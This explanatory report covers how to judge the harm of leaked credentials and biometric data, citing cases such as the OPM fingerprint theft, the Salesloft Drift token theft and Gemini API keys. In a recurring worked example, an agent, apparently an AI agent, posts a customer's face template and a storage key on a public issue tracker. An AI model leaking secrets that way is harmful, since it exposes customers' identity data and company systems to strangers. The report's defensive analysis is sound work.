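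A more recent attack doesn't require a stolen template. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, submitted made-up templates to face-recognition systems and observed only whether each attempt succeeded. Each answer reveals very little, but if a system accepts everything within a certain distance of the stored template, many answers together reveal the edge of that region and therefore its centre, which is the template. The researchers recovered the template almost exactly and generated a face image from it. Such images passed the system more than 98% of the time.

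They argue that the attack works against any protection that keeps recognition accurate, including encryption that never exposes the template, because an accurate system has to give informative answers. However, the attacker must bypass the camera and submit templates directly many times. Locking an account after a few failures would make this much harder.

### Templates that an operator can replace

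In 2001 Ratha, Connell and Bolle, researchers at IBM, proposed a way to make biometrics replaceable, which they called cancelable biometrics. The system distorts the image or its features in a deliberate, repeatable way before storing anything, for example by scrambling blocks of the picture. It applies the same distortion at every login and compares the distorted versions. If the stored version leaks, the operator chooses a different distortion and enrols the person again.

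A later method called biohashing applies the idea to embeddings. In simplified form:

1. At enrolment, the system computes the embedding *x* and generates a random matrix *R* for that person.
2. It multiplies the two to get *Rx*, a new list of numbers, and stores only whether each number is positive or negative. This string of bits is the template.
3. At login, it computes an embedding from the new picture, applies the same *R*, and counts how many bits differ.
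4. After a leak, the operator deletes the old template, generates a new matrix and asks the person for another picture.

For a suitably random matrix, the chance that any one bit differs is θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two embeddings in radians. If two pictures of the same person have embeddings 30 degrees apart, their templates would differ in about a sixth of their bits. Strangers' embeddings are typically close to 90 degrees apart, so about half their bits would differ. When the operator switches to a new matrix, the old and new templates of the same face also differ in about half their bits, so the stolen template matches no better than a stranger's would.

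The international standard for protecting biometric data, ISO/IEC 24745, sets requirements that such a scheme should meet:

- Irreversibility means that nobody can recover the face or fingerprint from the stored template.
- Unlinkability means that nobody can tell whether templates in two databases came from the same person.
- Renewability means that an operator can revoke a template and create a different one from the same trait.

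In the standard, "irreversible" describes a desirable property of a template, that a thief can't work back from it to the person, whereas an irreversible leak is one that nobody can undo. A poorly protected template is reversible in the standard's sense, so a leak of it can't be undone.

Renewability also depends on irreversibility. If a thief has only the old bits, changing the matrix revokes them, because they don't match anything computed with the new one. But changing the matrix doesn't stop a thief who has the raw image or has rebuilt one from the template. The thief can show that image to the camera, and the system will compute the embedding and apply the current matrix to it, just as it does for the real person.

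In practice, irreversibility is a matter of degree. Storing only signs discards a lot of information, but a thief who has both the bits and the matrix *R* can still narrow down the direction of *x* considerably. *R* is therefore best kept separately, for example on the user's own device. Researchers are still working on the problem for other schemes. *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (2026), for example, examines ways to make one kind of protected face template harder to invert.

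### The stolen OPM fingerprints

In the best-known theft of biometric data, intruders stole records of background investigations into government employees and contractors from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The records contained the Social Security numbers and other sensitive information of 21.5 million people. In September 2015, after finding archived records that nobody had analysed, OPM (2015) reported that the fingerprints of about 5.6 million of these people had been stolen, up from its earlier count of about 1.1 million.

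OPM reported that federal experts believed the ability to misuse fingerprint data was "limited" at the time but could change as technology evolved. The statement gave no reasons for this assessment. OPM said a working group that included the FBI would study possible misuse, and it promised to tell those affected if new methods appeared. It also offered them free identity theft protection, which could help with the stolen Social Security numbers but would do little against misuse of a fingerprint.

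The experts estimated how likely misuse was in 2015, not how harmful it could be. Such an estimate covers the whole exposure window for an API key that its owner revokes the same day, but only the first few of perhaps 50 years for a fingerprint stolen from a 30-year-old. Two years after Apple introduced fingerprint unlocking on the iPhone, Fortune (2015) pointed out that people can easily change their passwords but not their fingerprints.

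A thief could also use stolen fingerprints to identify people. An intelligence officer who travels under a false name can change passports, but a border scanner connected to the stolen files could still recognise the officer's prints. No American agency could revoke the prints in that case, because a foreign government would be running the check.

### Whether faces and fingerprints are secret at all

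Some security engineers think these worries wrongly assume that biometrics can be kept secret. People show their faces to everyone they meet and leave fingerprints on things they touch, so a system that relies on keeping either secret was never safe. NIST's digital identity guidelines likewise don't treat biometric characteristics as secrets, and they allow biometrics for login only together with a physical device. The protection should come from the device and from liveness checks, which test whether the sensor is reading a living person rather than a photograph, mask or artificial finger. By this argument, a leaked face image adds little risk, because an attacker could have found one online.

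The argument is sound as advice for designing a login system. An operator can't change anyone's face but can improve the liveness check, which partly revokes stolen images by making them less useful. But early liveness checks often failed. In 2002 Matsumoto and colleagues made fingers out of gelatine, some from prints left on glass, and fooled all 11 fingerprint systems they tested. A liveness check at the camera also doesn't stop an attacker who bypasses the camera and submits data directly, as Rahimi and colleagues assumed an attacker could.

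The argument is weaker for harms other than false logins. Lifting one print from a glass requires being near the right person. The OPM intruders stole the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people, along with their Social Security numbers and other sensitive information. Someone may already have been able to get any one of those prints, but a foreign intelligence service would value the whole collection far more, and that was not available before. Liveness checks don't stop anyone from searching the files to recognise people, because they only guard against impersonation.

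The customer whose face template the agent posted in the issue-tracker example is exposed to both kinds of harm. If the company used a cancelable scheme and the matrix didn't leak, it can enrol the customer again, and the posted template becomes nearly useless. If it stored a plain embedding, it can add a stronger liveness check to its own login page, but it can't stop a stranger from rebuilding the face and searching the web for other pictures of the customer.

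## Measuring what a leaked credential gives access to

The harm a leaked credential can do depends on what it gives access to. To grade the leak of the storage key in the issue-tracker example, the company has to find out which files were in the storage, what the key allowed its holder to do with them, and whether any of them contained other credentials.

### Grading by type

Many tools that look for leaked credentials grade each one by its type, without measuring what it gives access to. Palo Alto Networks' *Investigate, prioritize, and remediate secrets issues*, the manual for a commercial product, describes a severity field that rates "the credential class in isolation". A separate urgency field accounts for whether the credential works, whether the code containing it is public, and what privileges it grants.

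Grading a leaked credential by its type is quick, because a scanner can often recognise the type from the string and the code around it. But a password for a database of invented test records gets the same grade as one for a hospital's patient records, because both are database passwords.

*RiskHarvester* (Basak, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that grades a leaked database password by the data it gives access to and by how easily an outsider could connect to the database. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a similar rule that credentials get the same grade as the data they give access to.

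### How RiskHarvester computes a score

RiskHarvester works from source code alone. It never logs in to the database, which would usually be illegal for an outsider and risky even for the owner. It has four steps:

1. It pairs each password with the database it opens. Often both are in one line of code, in the standard form *user:password@host:port/database*. If they are in separate variables, the program traces which password and which address the code passes to the same connection function. If that fails too, it looks for an address within three lines of the password.
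2. It infers what kind of data the database holds. The code that uses a database usually names its tables and columns, as in a query for "patient_name" and "blood_type". The program compares these names with 113 categories of data, which the researchers adapted from a Google service for finding sensitive data. It matches both spelling and meaning, so that "CELL_NO" counts as a phone number. Each category has a high, moderate or low sensitivity.
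3. It estimates how easily an outsider could reach the database. It checks whether the address is real or a placeholder such as "www.example.com", whether it is public, whether internet scans have found a machine there, and whether the database's port (the numbered channel on which it accepts connections) is open. For the last two checks it looks up the results of earlier scans by Censys, a company that surveys the internet, so it doesn't have to contact the machine.
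4. It converts both ratings to points and multiplies them.

| Value of the data | Points | Ease of attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, such as passport numbers | 100 | Easy: the database's port is open to the internet | 100 |
| Moderate, such as people's names | 40 | Moderate: scans find the machine, but not an open database port | 40 |
| Low, such as names of organisations | 5 | Difficult: the address is public, but scans find nothing there | 8 |
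| Unspecified, when no category matches | 1 | Very difficult: only programs on the same machine can connect | 1 |

A leaked password to a database of passport numbers, at a public address where scans find nothing, scores 100 × 8 = 800 because the data is valuable (100) but an attack would be difficult (8). A password to a test database with an open port and no recognisable data scores 1 × 100 = 100. A scanner that grades secrets by type would rate the two passwords equally.

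The points are rough estimates that three of the researchers chose in two rounds of Protection Poker, a game in which players estimate security risks by picking from a fixed set of numbers. Those choices can change how passwords rank. The passport database scores 800, while a database of people's names on a machine that scans can find scores 40 × 40 = 1,600. If the researchers had given "difficult" 20 points instead of 8, the passport database would have scored 2,000 and ranked higher.

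Multiplying also hides the difference between severity and likelihood. A passport database that accepts connections only from its own machine scores 100 × 1 = 100, the same as the open test database. Only the value of the data measures severity, so a team that wants to know how bad a leak could be should record that value separately.

### How well the score works

To test the program, Basak and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 1,791 password-database pairs from 188 GitHub repositories. Two of the researchers read the code and recorded the correct names and data categories by hand.

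RiskHarvester found 90% of the database, table and column names (recall), and 95% of the names it reported were correct (precision). It did worst on column names, missing 15% of them, partly because some repositories contained code in languages it could not fully analyse. It identified placeholder addresses with 96% precision and 94% recall.

The program was less reliable at assigning names to data categories, with a precision of 85%. For example, it took "credit_limit" for a credit card number and "tax_rate" for a tax identity number, because the terms start with the same word. Such a mistake can matter more than a missed column because it may change a database's value rating, and moving up one rating can multiply the score by as much as eight.

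These tests show that the program reads code fairly well, but not that passwords with higher scores cause more harm when they leak. Showing that would require a record of what happened after real leaks.

The researchers also surveyed developers to find out whether the scores would change which passwords they removed first. They wrote to 500 people who had committed passwords in the benchmark, and 52 replied. Each respondent saw three leaked database passwords, all graded "critical" by an existing scanner, and received more information in three rounds:

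- At first they saw little more than the passwords. Password A looked real, while B and C were both "123456". Of the 52 respondents, 41 would have removed A first.
- Next they saw the addresses. A worked only on its own machine, while B and C were for databases at public addresses. Of the 41, 38 now put B and C ahead of A.
- Finally they saw the risk scores and the reasons for them. C opened phone numbers and email addresses on a reachable machine and had the highest score. A opened high-value data and scored 100, and B opened low-value data and scored 40. This time 45 of the 52 chose the order C, A, B, as the researchers had predicted.

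The change in the second round is the more convincing result, because the respondents worked out for themselves what an address implied. In the third round, they ranked the passwords in the order of three scores they had just seen. Some gave good reasons, and one admitted to not having considered the value of the data before, but others may have just trusted the scores. The survey had no comparison group that saw the data categories without the scores, and nobody ranked a long list of real alerts.

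The score also omits revocability and exposure time, two of the factors that determine what a leak can do. A password that the owner can change in a minute scores the same as one built into thousands of devices, and a password that leaked this morning scores the same as one that has been public for three years. Some respondents suggested that the ease rating should also reflect which privileges an attack requires and whether the attacker could move on to other systems. The score omits the privileges that the password grants, so a password that can only read one table scores the same as one that can delete the whole database if both open the same data.

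### Asking the provider what a key can do

For many kinds of key, the owner can find out the key's privileges by asking the service that accepts it, a process called permission enumeration. GitGuardian's *Secrets Analyzers* gives the example of two Slack keys that look alike, though one can read a user's profile and the other can read everything.

In *TruffleHog Now Analyzes Permissions Of API Keys and Passwords*, Ayrey announced a function for measuring what a leaked credential gives access to in TruffleHog, Truffle Security's scanner. When the user runs the "analyze" command and pastes in a working key, the program tries to establish who created the key, which resources it can access, and what it can do with each. Ayrey argues that resources and permissions are informative only together, because permission to delete repositories is harmless if the key has no access to any.

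The difficulty is to find out what a key can do without doing it. Nobody wants to test whether a key can delete a customer database by deleting one. Truffle Security's *Self-discovery analyzers* lists three techniques that avoid this:

- Some services state a key's permissions in the headers of their replies, the technical information that comes before the content. One harmless request is then enough.
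- The program can make requests that change nothing, such as asking for a list of projects, and note which ones succeed.
- To test for permission to change something, the program can send a deliberately faulty request. It might ask the service to create a user but leave out the name. If the service replies that the key isn't allowed to create users, the key lacks the permission. If it complains about the missing name, the key probably has it.

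The last technique works only if the service checks permissions before it checks the rest of the request. Otherwise, every key gets the error about the missing name.

A GitHub personal access token can give access to more than its owner expects. A token of the older type can have the same access as the developer who created it. Someone who has worked in several organisations for ten years may have access to hundreds of repositories, and a token they made for one small script can give access to all of them. As Ayrey explains, a thief who can write to those repositories could insert malicious code that runs on other people's systems, while one who can only read them could search for more keys.

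Permission enumeration works for only some types of key. At launch, TruffleHog could analyse about 30 of the more than 800 types it could detect. GitGuardian lists about 40 types, including keys for Stripe, OpenAI and Slack, but not for AWS. On the large cloud platforms, a key's permissions may depend on rules spread across an account, and the key alone may not be enough to discover them. Truffle Security's *Analyze secrets* describes a second method that reads these rules by connecting to the owner's cloud account, but this method covers only Google Cloud and is available only to paying customers.

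A leaked key's permissions are also harder to determine after the key is revoked. GitGuardian skips a key that it can't confirm is valid, because a service won't return the permissions of a key it no longer accepts. Revoking a leaked key at once is usually the right response, but the team then has to reconstruct the key's permissions from the provider's settings and logs. The team should therefore record those settings before deleting the key if this takes only seconds. A company could also enumerate the permissions of its keys before any of them leak.

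Finally, a list of permissions doesn't describe what the files contain. In the issue-tracker example, enumeration might show that the key could read every file in two storage folders, but not that one of those folders contained a password.

### Following one secret to the next

The blast radius includes everything a thief can reach through further secrets found on the way, so it has a recursive definition: it is whatever the leaked credential opens directly, plus the blast radius of every secret that the thief can obtain there. If *A*(*k*) stands for what the credential *k* opens directly, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the further secrets obtainable within *A*(*k*), then

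*B*(*k*) = *A*(*k*) ∪ *B*(*s*₁) ∪ … ∪ *B*(*s*ₙ)

where ∪ means that the sets are combined and anything in more than one of them counts once.

Secrets can give access to each other in a loop. For example, a backup may contain the key that opens it, and applying the formula would then never end. A team can avoid this by keeping a list of credentials and adding each one only once.

Suppose the storage key that the agent posted opens two folders. One contains product photos, and the other contains a nightly backup of the company's website. The calculation goes as follows:

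1. The list starts with the storage key. It opens the photos and the backup.
2. The backup includes a settings file with the password to the customer database. The team adds the password to the list.
3. The database contains the names and national identity numbers of 30,000 customers, and also a token for the service that sends the company's emails. The team adds the token.
4. The token lets its holder send email in the company's name. It doesn't open anything that contains another secret, so the calculation ends.

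The blast radius consists of the photos, the backup, the records of 30,000 customers and the ability to send email as the company. The customer records and the ability to send email are downstream access. If the company had looked only at what the storage key opened directly, it would have graded the leak as the loss of some photos and website files. Including the rest of the chain also raises the number of people affected from the 40 customers named in the log to 30,000.

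The definition should count a secret only if the thief could use it. If the database accepts connections only from the company's own network, a stranger with the password couldn't log in, and RiskHarvester would give the database few points for ease of attack. But the network restriction protects the database only as long as no other secret on the list gets the thief inside the network. A key that can start a new machine in the company's cloud account might do that, and the password would then work. The team therefore has to recheck the secrets it set aside each time it adds a new one to the list.

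Write access can also expose more passwords, though less obviously. A thief who can change a program's code but can't read any passwords could add a line that sends out whatever passwords the program uses when it next runs, so those passwords belong in the calculation too.

A calculated blast radius describes what a thief could have done, which may be much more than what the thief did. It also depends on how completely the owner knows where the secrets are. GitGuardian notes that software that maps the connections between a company's systems leaves out any path that nobody has mapped. Old backups, chat messages and support tickets are easy to overlook, so the calculated radius is often too small.

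The company in the example would also have to revoke more than one credential. Revoking the storage key at minute 45 keeps strangers out of the storage, but a stranger who downloaded the backup before then still has the database password, which works until the company changes it.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 an attacker searched for secrets in this way at hundreds of companies. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that customers can connect to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection uses an OAuth token, which lets one service act in a customer's account at another without the password.

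Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), writing for Google's threat intelligence group in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe how an attacker they call UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens to get into the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. The attacker first counted records of various kinds, then exported large volumes of them, including user details and support cases.

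The attacker then searched the exported data for more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data. Larsen and colleagues concluded that collecting credentials was the main purpose of the theft. Support cases are a promising place to find credentials, presumably because customers reporting a fault paste in the same kind of logs and settings that people post on public issue trackers.

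On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift tokens for the connection, including the refresh tokens. This ended the attacker's access to Salesforce, but not to any other system whose key was in the exported records. Salesloft could not revoke those keys, because they belonged to its customers or to the customers' own customers. Google advised each affected organisation to search its Salesforce records for credentials, revoke and replace every one it found, and check whether anyone had used them. The attacker had deleted the export jobs, but the logs survived, so organisations could still see which records the attacker had requested.

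The first estimate of the blast radius was too small. Salesloft initially indicated that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the attack, Google reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. It told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

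Larsen and colleagues document the first two steps of the attack, from the Drift tokens to the Salesforce records and from those records to the credentials in them. They don't report a break-in at AWS or Snowflake using a key found this way. The case is good evidence that attackers look for further secrets, but weaker evidence of how often they succeed in using them.

### When access grows after the leak

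What a key gives access to can change over time, as a large group of Google API keys shows, and the calculation so far doesn't account for this.

For years Google told developers that API keys for services such as Maps were not secrets. A website that displays a Google map has to include a key in its page, where any visitor can read it. The key identified the project that Google should bill, and a stranger who copied it could do little more than run up charges for maps.

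Google later launched the Gemini API, which lets programs use its language models, and made it accept the same kind of key as Google Maps. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, published by Truffle Security in February 2026, reported that this can give keys that are already public access to Gemini. For example, a developer publishes a Maps key in a website, following Google's instructions, and three years later a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same Google project. Unless somebody has restricted the key to certain services, it now works for Gemini as well. Anyone who copies it from the website can read files that the project has uploaded to Gemini and use the models at the owner's expense. Google didn't notify the owner of the change.

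Leon's team searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 working keys with this access. Their owners included large financial institutions and security companies. One key came from the website of a Google product and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The team confirmed that the key worked by using it to request a list of available Gemini models. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) also describes a scan by the security company Quokka, which found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps. It is unclear from that figure how many of the keys worked for Gemini.

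There is less evidence of actual misuse. In February it was not known whether anyone had exploited the problem. One developer claimed on Reddit that a stolen key had led to charges of $82,314 in two days, compared with the usual $180 a month. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) mentions similar messages from other developers, one of whom claimed a bill of $1 million. These are the victims' own accounts, and they don't establish that each key was an old public one.

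Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After Leon's team sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December and began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. A spokesperson confirmed to The Hacker News that Google had worked with the researchers on the issue. According to a Google announcement, the Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026. Google's documentation lists September 2026 as the date for rejecting all old-style keys, in favour of a new kind that works only for Gemini by default.

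In this case, the keys became secrets only after they had been put online. A security team that examined one in 2023 would have been right to grade it as harmless, but that grade would later have become wrong even though neither the key nor the website had changed.

A grade for a working key is therefore valid only for the day somebody checked its access. Revocation ends this uncertainty, because a key that no service accepts can't gain new permissions. If the owner leaves a key in place because it seems harmless, somebody has to keep checking it. GitGuardian repeats its analysis every day for open alerts less than a year old, but never for older alerts that a user has chosen to ignore. An old Maps key is the sort of finding a user would have ignored.

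### What breaks when the owner rotates a credential

Engineers also use "blast radius" to mean the set of programs that stop working when the owner rotates a shared credential. Palo Alto Networks uses the term in both senses and calls the second the "rotation blast radius". If only one program uses a password, the owner can replace it there and restart the program, but if 30 programs use it, each one fails until somebody gives it the new password.

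How much a leaked credential gives access to can differ greatly from how much disruption replacing it causes. An administrator's key may open every file in the company, yet replacing it disrupts almost nothing if only one backup program uses it. Fifty programs may depend on a key for looking up public exchange rates, even though that key may open nothing of value.

GitGuardian illustrates the second meaning with a small demonstration system for processing orders. A server stores a database password in plain text. Two other programs, one that moves orders forward and one that lets staff monitor them, depend on the server but don't hold the password. Changing the password restarts the server, which can interrupt both programs, so a list of the programs that hold the password would leave out some that the change can affect.

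The sets can also overlap. A thief who can delete the database in that demonstration could stop the same two programs that a careless rotation would. The interruption counts towards the severity of the leak if a thief can cause it, but it is a drawback of the response if only the owner's repair would cause it.

If a form has a single field for "blast radius", one reader might respond to a large value by revoking the key immediately, and another by waiting until every program has a replacement. Waiting avoids an outage but gives the thief more time. In its checklist for leaked Gemini keys, Google advises owners to create a new key, update the application and disable the old key only once the new one works. That order is sensible for a key that gives access to little, but if the key opens patient records, a few minutes of downtime would usually do less harm than leaving it active.

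In the issue-tracker example, the company took 45 minutes to revoke the storage key. Perhaps the website and the nightly backup program also used it, and staff wanted to replace it in both first. Those two programs would explain the delay, but they don't affect how much a stranger could reach in the meantime, which depends on the backup, the database and the email service.

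## How long a secret was exposed and who could have copied it

The company in the issue-tracker example knows that its storage key was on a public page for 20 minutes and worked for at least 45 minutes. It doesn't know whether anyone copied the key. If nobody did, the 30,000 customer records the key gave access to are still safe.

### Six points in time

| Event | In the example | How the company can find out |
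|---|---|---|
| Leak: strangers can first obtain the key | Minute 0 | The issue tracker shows when the post went up |
| First copy: a stranger saves the key | Unknown | Usually only by inference |
| First use: a stranger tries the key | Unknown until staff check | The cloud provider's logs, if they go back far enough |
| Detection: the company learns of the leak | Minute 20 | Its own records |
| Revocation: the company disables the key | Minute 45 | The provider's logs |
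| Revocation in effect: the last server stops accepting the key | Minute 45 at the earliest, or about minute 68 for one of the slow Google keys | Testing the key until it fails |

The hardest date to establish is when the secret was first copied. A website receives the same request whether or not the reader saves the page, and most sites don't show authors who has loaded their pages.

The date of a commit can overstate how long a secret has been public. If a developer commits a key to a private repository in 2022 and makes the repository public in 2026, the general public can read the key only from 2026 onward.

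Detection can take much longer than 20 minutes. Google's annual report on break-ins, *M-Trends 2025*, gives a median "dwell time" (how long an intruder is inside a victim's systems before anyone notices) of 11 days for 2024, up from 10 the year before. The figure covers break-ins of all kinds, so it is only a rough guide to how long a leaked key goes unnoticed.

The last two events never happen for the identity numbers and the face template in the same post. This data would also first be used where the company keeps no logs, such as on a lender's application form.

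Some products score the age of a leaked credential, which is easy to confuse with the time since it leaked. GitGuardian's yearly report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), lists age among the details the company's software uses to rank incidents. A five-year-old key that leaked this morning has been exposed for a few hours, while a key created and published last March has been exposed for almost its whole life. Age is still useful because it limits how long a key can have been exposed, and because an old key has had more time to spread to other programs. But a form that records only one of the two should record the time since the leak.

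### Who could see it

How likely a copy is depends on the audience, for which ENISA's severity formula also gives points.

The smallest audience is one known recipient. Suppose a clerk emails a list of patients to the wrong supplier, and the supplier confirms having deleted it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its guidelines on reporting data breaches that the sender may treat the recipient as "trusted" if the two have an ongoing relationship and the sender knows enough about the recipient's procedures and history to expect cooperation. This can apply even if the recipient has opened the file. The sender must still record the breach, but may no longer have to report it to the regulator or to the patients.

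Trust in the recipient makes harm less likely but no less severe, although the EDPB says it may "eradicate the severity of the consequences". If the supplier turned out to be dishonest, the list would do just as much damage. The supplier's confirmation of deletion also doesn't prove that every copy is gone, since they may have forgotten the one in last night's mail backup.

A leak to only a few people can still do serious harm if they are the wrong people. The EDPB gives the example of an adoptive parent's name and address being disclosed to a birth parent, which could have very severe consequences for the adoptive parent and the child. Deleting the message would hardly help, because the birth parent could easily remember the address.

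Occasionally an owner can show that nobody outside had access. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company reports the loss of a USB key containing customer data, then finds it misfiled in its own offices. Because this shows there was no leak, the company can ask the regulator to amend the report.

An internal chat channel has a larger audience that is harder to list, including contractors, programs connected to the channel, people who join later and anyone who breaks in. GitGuardian found that 28% of the internal incidents it recorded in 2025 were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. It rated 57% of these as critical, compared with 44% of those found only in code. It suggests that people often paste credentials into such tools while fixing something urgent.

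Outsiders can gain access to an internal secret without anyone changing a setting. In October 2025, a group called Crimson Collective stole 570 gigabytes from an internal code server at the software company Red Hat, according to GitGuardian. The files came from 28,000 repositories used in consulting work and included customers' keys and passwords. A year earlier, a grader could reasonably have described the audience for one of those passwords as Red Hat's consultants.

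Anyone can read a public page. Automated programs read many of them, and some save what they read. The HTTP Archive, for example, stores full copies of pages from the websites that Chrome users visit most. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) searched this archive for exposed credentials, concentrating on 14 providers including AWS, Stripe and OpenAI, and contacted the providers to check whether the credentials worked. Deleting the original page leaves the archive's copy in place, and the page's owner may not know that copy exists.

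### How quickly strangers try a leaked key

Researchers plant decoys to find out how fast strangers act on a public leak. A typical decoy is a real AWS key with no permissions. Anyone who tries it gets nothing, but AWS logs the attempt and the researcher receives an alert.

In one of the more recent tests, which Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes, the company Clutch Security left decoys in four kinds of place:

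- sites for hosting code (GitHub and GitLab)
- public collections of ready-made software (Docker Hub, npm, PyPI and Crates.io)
- sites for sharing bits of text or code, such as Pastebin and JSFiddle
- forums, including Stack Overflow and Reddit.

Attackers tended to find and try the keys on GitHub and Docker Hub within a few minutes, and those on PyPI within several hours.

Another company, Cybenari, ran a similar test and got different results for some of the same sites. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* lists the test's fastest times. prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets*, which appears to describe the same test, says the researcher made one AWS decoy for each of 13 places and recorded the time, IP address and method of each attempt.

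Several smaller tests also measured how soon someone would use a decoy secret. *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (Kaduri and Braun, 2023), from the security company Orca, describes a GitHub decoy that was used after two minutes. Truffle Security put decoys on three code-hosting sites and counted 43 uses on GitHub in the first hour, 2 on GitLab, and none on Bitbucket in 48 hours. nelson.cloud's *Publishing Fake AWS API Keys on My Site* describes a decoy that the owner of a personal website left in a file called ".env", where programmers often keep passwords. The first alert came about two minutes later.

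| Place | Fastest use in Cybenari's test | Other decoys |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Under 60 seconds | |
| PyPI | 119 seconds | Several hours (Clutch) |
| GitHub | 127 seconds | 2 minutes (Orca), a few minutes (Clutch) |
| Pastebin | 50 minutes | |
| Ordinary web server | 47 hours | About 2 minutes (nelson.cloud) |
| Docker Hub | 6.9 days | A few minutes (Clutch) |
| Bitbucket | | None in 48 hours (Truffle Security) |

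The tests gave similar results for GitHub, where a key may have only a couple of minutes before it is found. Truffle Security points out that GitHub publishes a live feed of new commits, which makes it easy for a program to check each one. The other results vary too much to give a reliable time for any site. With one decoy per place, a single curious visitor can change the result from days to minutes. The results for the two web servers may differ because scanners routinely request a file called ".env" from every site, but that is a guess.

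Some decoys go unused. In an older experiment called Project SpaceCrab, there was an 83% chance that someone would use a key posted in a public GitHub repository, according to Dark Reading's *Hunting Cybercriminals with AWS Honey Tokens*. The people who do use decoys aren't always thieves. Someone at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, posted decoys on GitHub and got so many alerts that he turned them off, but almost all of them came from one company.

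Decoys show when a secret is first used, which can be well after it is first copied. *How Bad Can It Git* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) measured how soon copying becomes possible by uploading a known piece of text to GitHub once a minute for 24 hours and searching the site until it appeared. The median wait was 20 seconds, and the longest was over 4 minutes. The paper also found that one account searching every half hour would see 99% of the new files that matched its searches. These measurements are from around 2018, so they are better evidence that fast discovery has long been easy than of how quickly new files appear in GitHub's search today.

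There is little evidence about the gap between copying a key and trying it. An article on longform.social reports six cases from May 2026 in which systems for running AI software exposed AWS credentials. The gap ranged from 30 to 105 seconds. Other machines kept trying the credentials for at least 17 hours after the exposed system went offline. Six cases can't establish a typical gap, and they leave out anyone who copied credentials without trying them.

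Researchers can count how often a file is downloaded, though they can't plant a fake diagnosis that alerts them when someone acts on it. APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) describes a pilot experiment with public cloud storage that contained a fake client list of names, home addresses and Social Security numbers. Of the 6,567 internet addresses that contacted the storage, more than 700 tried to download something. The client list was the most popular file, with 160 downloads from 88 addresses. Visitors also uploaded 206 files, only two of which contained a warning that the storage was public. The researchers could count downloads because they controlled the storage and logged every request. A company may be able to do the same if it leaks personal data from its own server, but usually not if it leaks the data on someone else's website.

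### Estimating the chance of a copy

A simple model helps when nobody can observe the first copy. Let *m* be the median time until someone copies the secret, and assume that, as long as nobody has copied it, a copy is equally likely at every moment. The chance that someone has copied it after it has been public for time *T* is then

*P*(*T*) = 1 − 2^(−*T*/*m*)

The chance that nobody has copied the secret halves with each period of length *m*. If *m* is 15 minutes and a post stays up for 45 minutes, that chance falls to 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%, so the chance that someone has copied the secret is 87.5%. Both durations are illustrative, and no experiment has measured *m* for a typical issue tracker.

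In the issue-tracker example, the employee deleted the post after 20 minutes, so *T* is 20, even though the key worked for longer. With the same *m*, the chance that someone copied the key is about 60%. Deleting the post early was therefore worth doing, but someone had probably still copied the key.

The curve flattens over time as the chance that someone has already copied the secret approaches 100%. If the page is obscure and *m* is a week, the first day adds more than 9 percentage points to that chance, and the hundredth adds about 0.0005 percentage points.

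Taking the post down on day 100 instead of day 99 makes almost no difference to whether anyone has the identity numbers, though it may still keep them from a second or third person. The extra day matters more for the storage key, because a thief who copied it on day 3 can use it until the company revokes it, and can read the records of customers who joined in the meantime.

The result depends heavily on *m*. If *m* were 2 minutes, close to the times for GitHub decoys, there would be a 99.9% chance that the 20-minute post was copied. If *m* were 47 hours, the time for Cybenari's web server, the chance would be 0.5%. These values of *m* are based on times to first use for individual decoys, not medians, so they only show how wide the range is.

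The assumption that a copy is equally likely at every moment is also doubtful. Programs that follow a live feed look at a post when it is new and may never return. If they miss it, the chance of a copy in the next hour is lower than the model predicts. Some pages may never attract anyone looking for secrets, in which case the curve would level off below 100%. The model is more useful for comparing responses, such as deleting a post after 5 minutes or after 20, than for deciding that a secret is safe.

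### Keys that still work years later

Most owners don't take a leaked key down quickly. Meli and colleagues monitored the keys they found on GitHub and saw owners remove about 6% within an hour, just over 12% within a day, and only 19% within 16 days. Every key that owners removed was still in the repository's history, where anyone could read it.

The study recorded whether a key was still visible, but the researchers never tried one, so it doesn't show how many still worked. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that had leaked on public GitHub and that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. GitGuardian reports 66% for credentials from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

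These figures suggest that owners who revoke a leaked credential often do so fairly soon. Nearly a quarter of the credentials from 2025 had already stopped working, and the share was only 13 percentage points higher for those from 2022. But these are different groups of credentials, and the mix of types may have changed between them.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it benefits when the problem looks large. It also doesn't give the number of credentials it retested. It can test only the types of credentials it knows how to check, and owners of other types may behave differently. GitGuardian also estimates that about 10% of valid credentials can do little harm.

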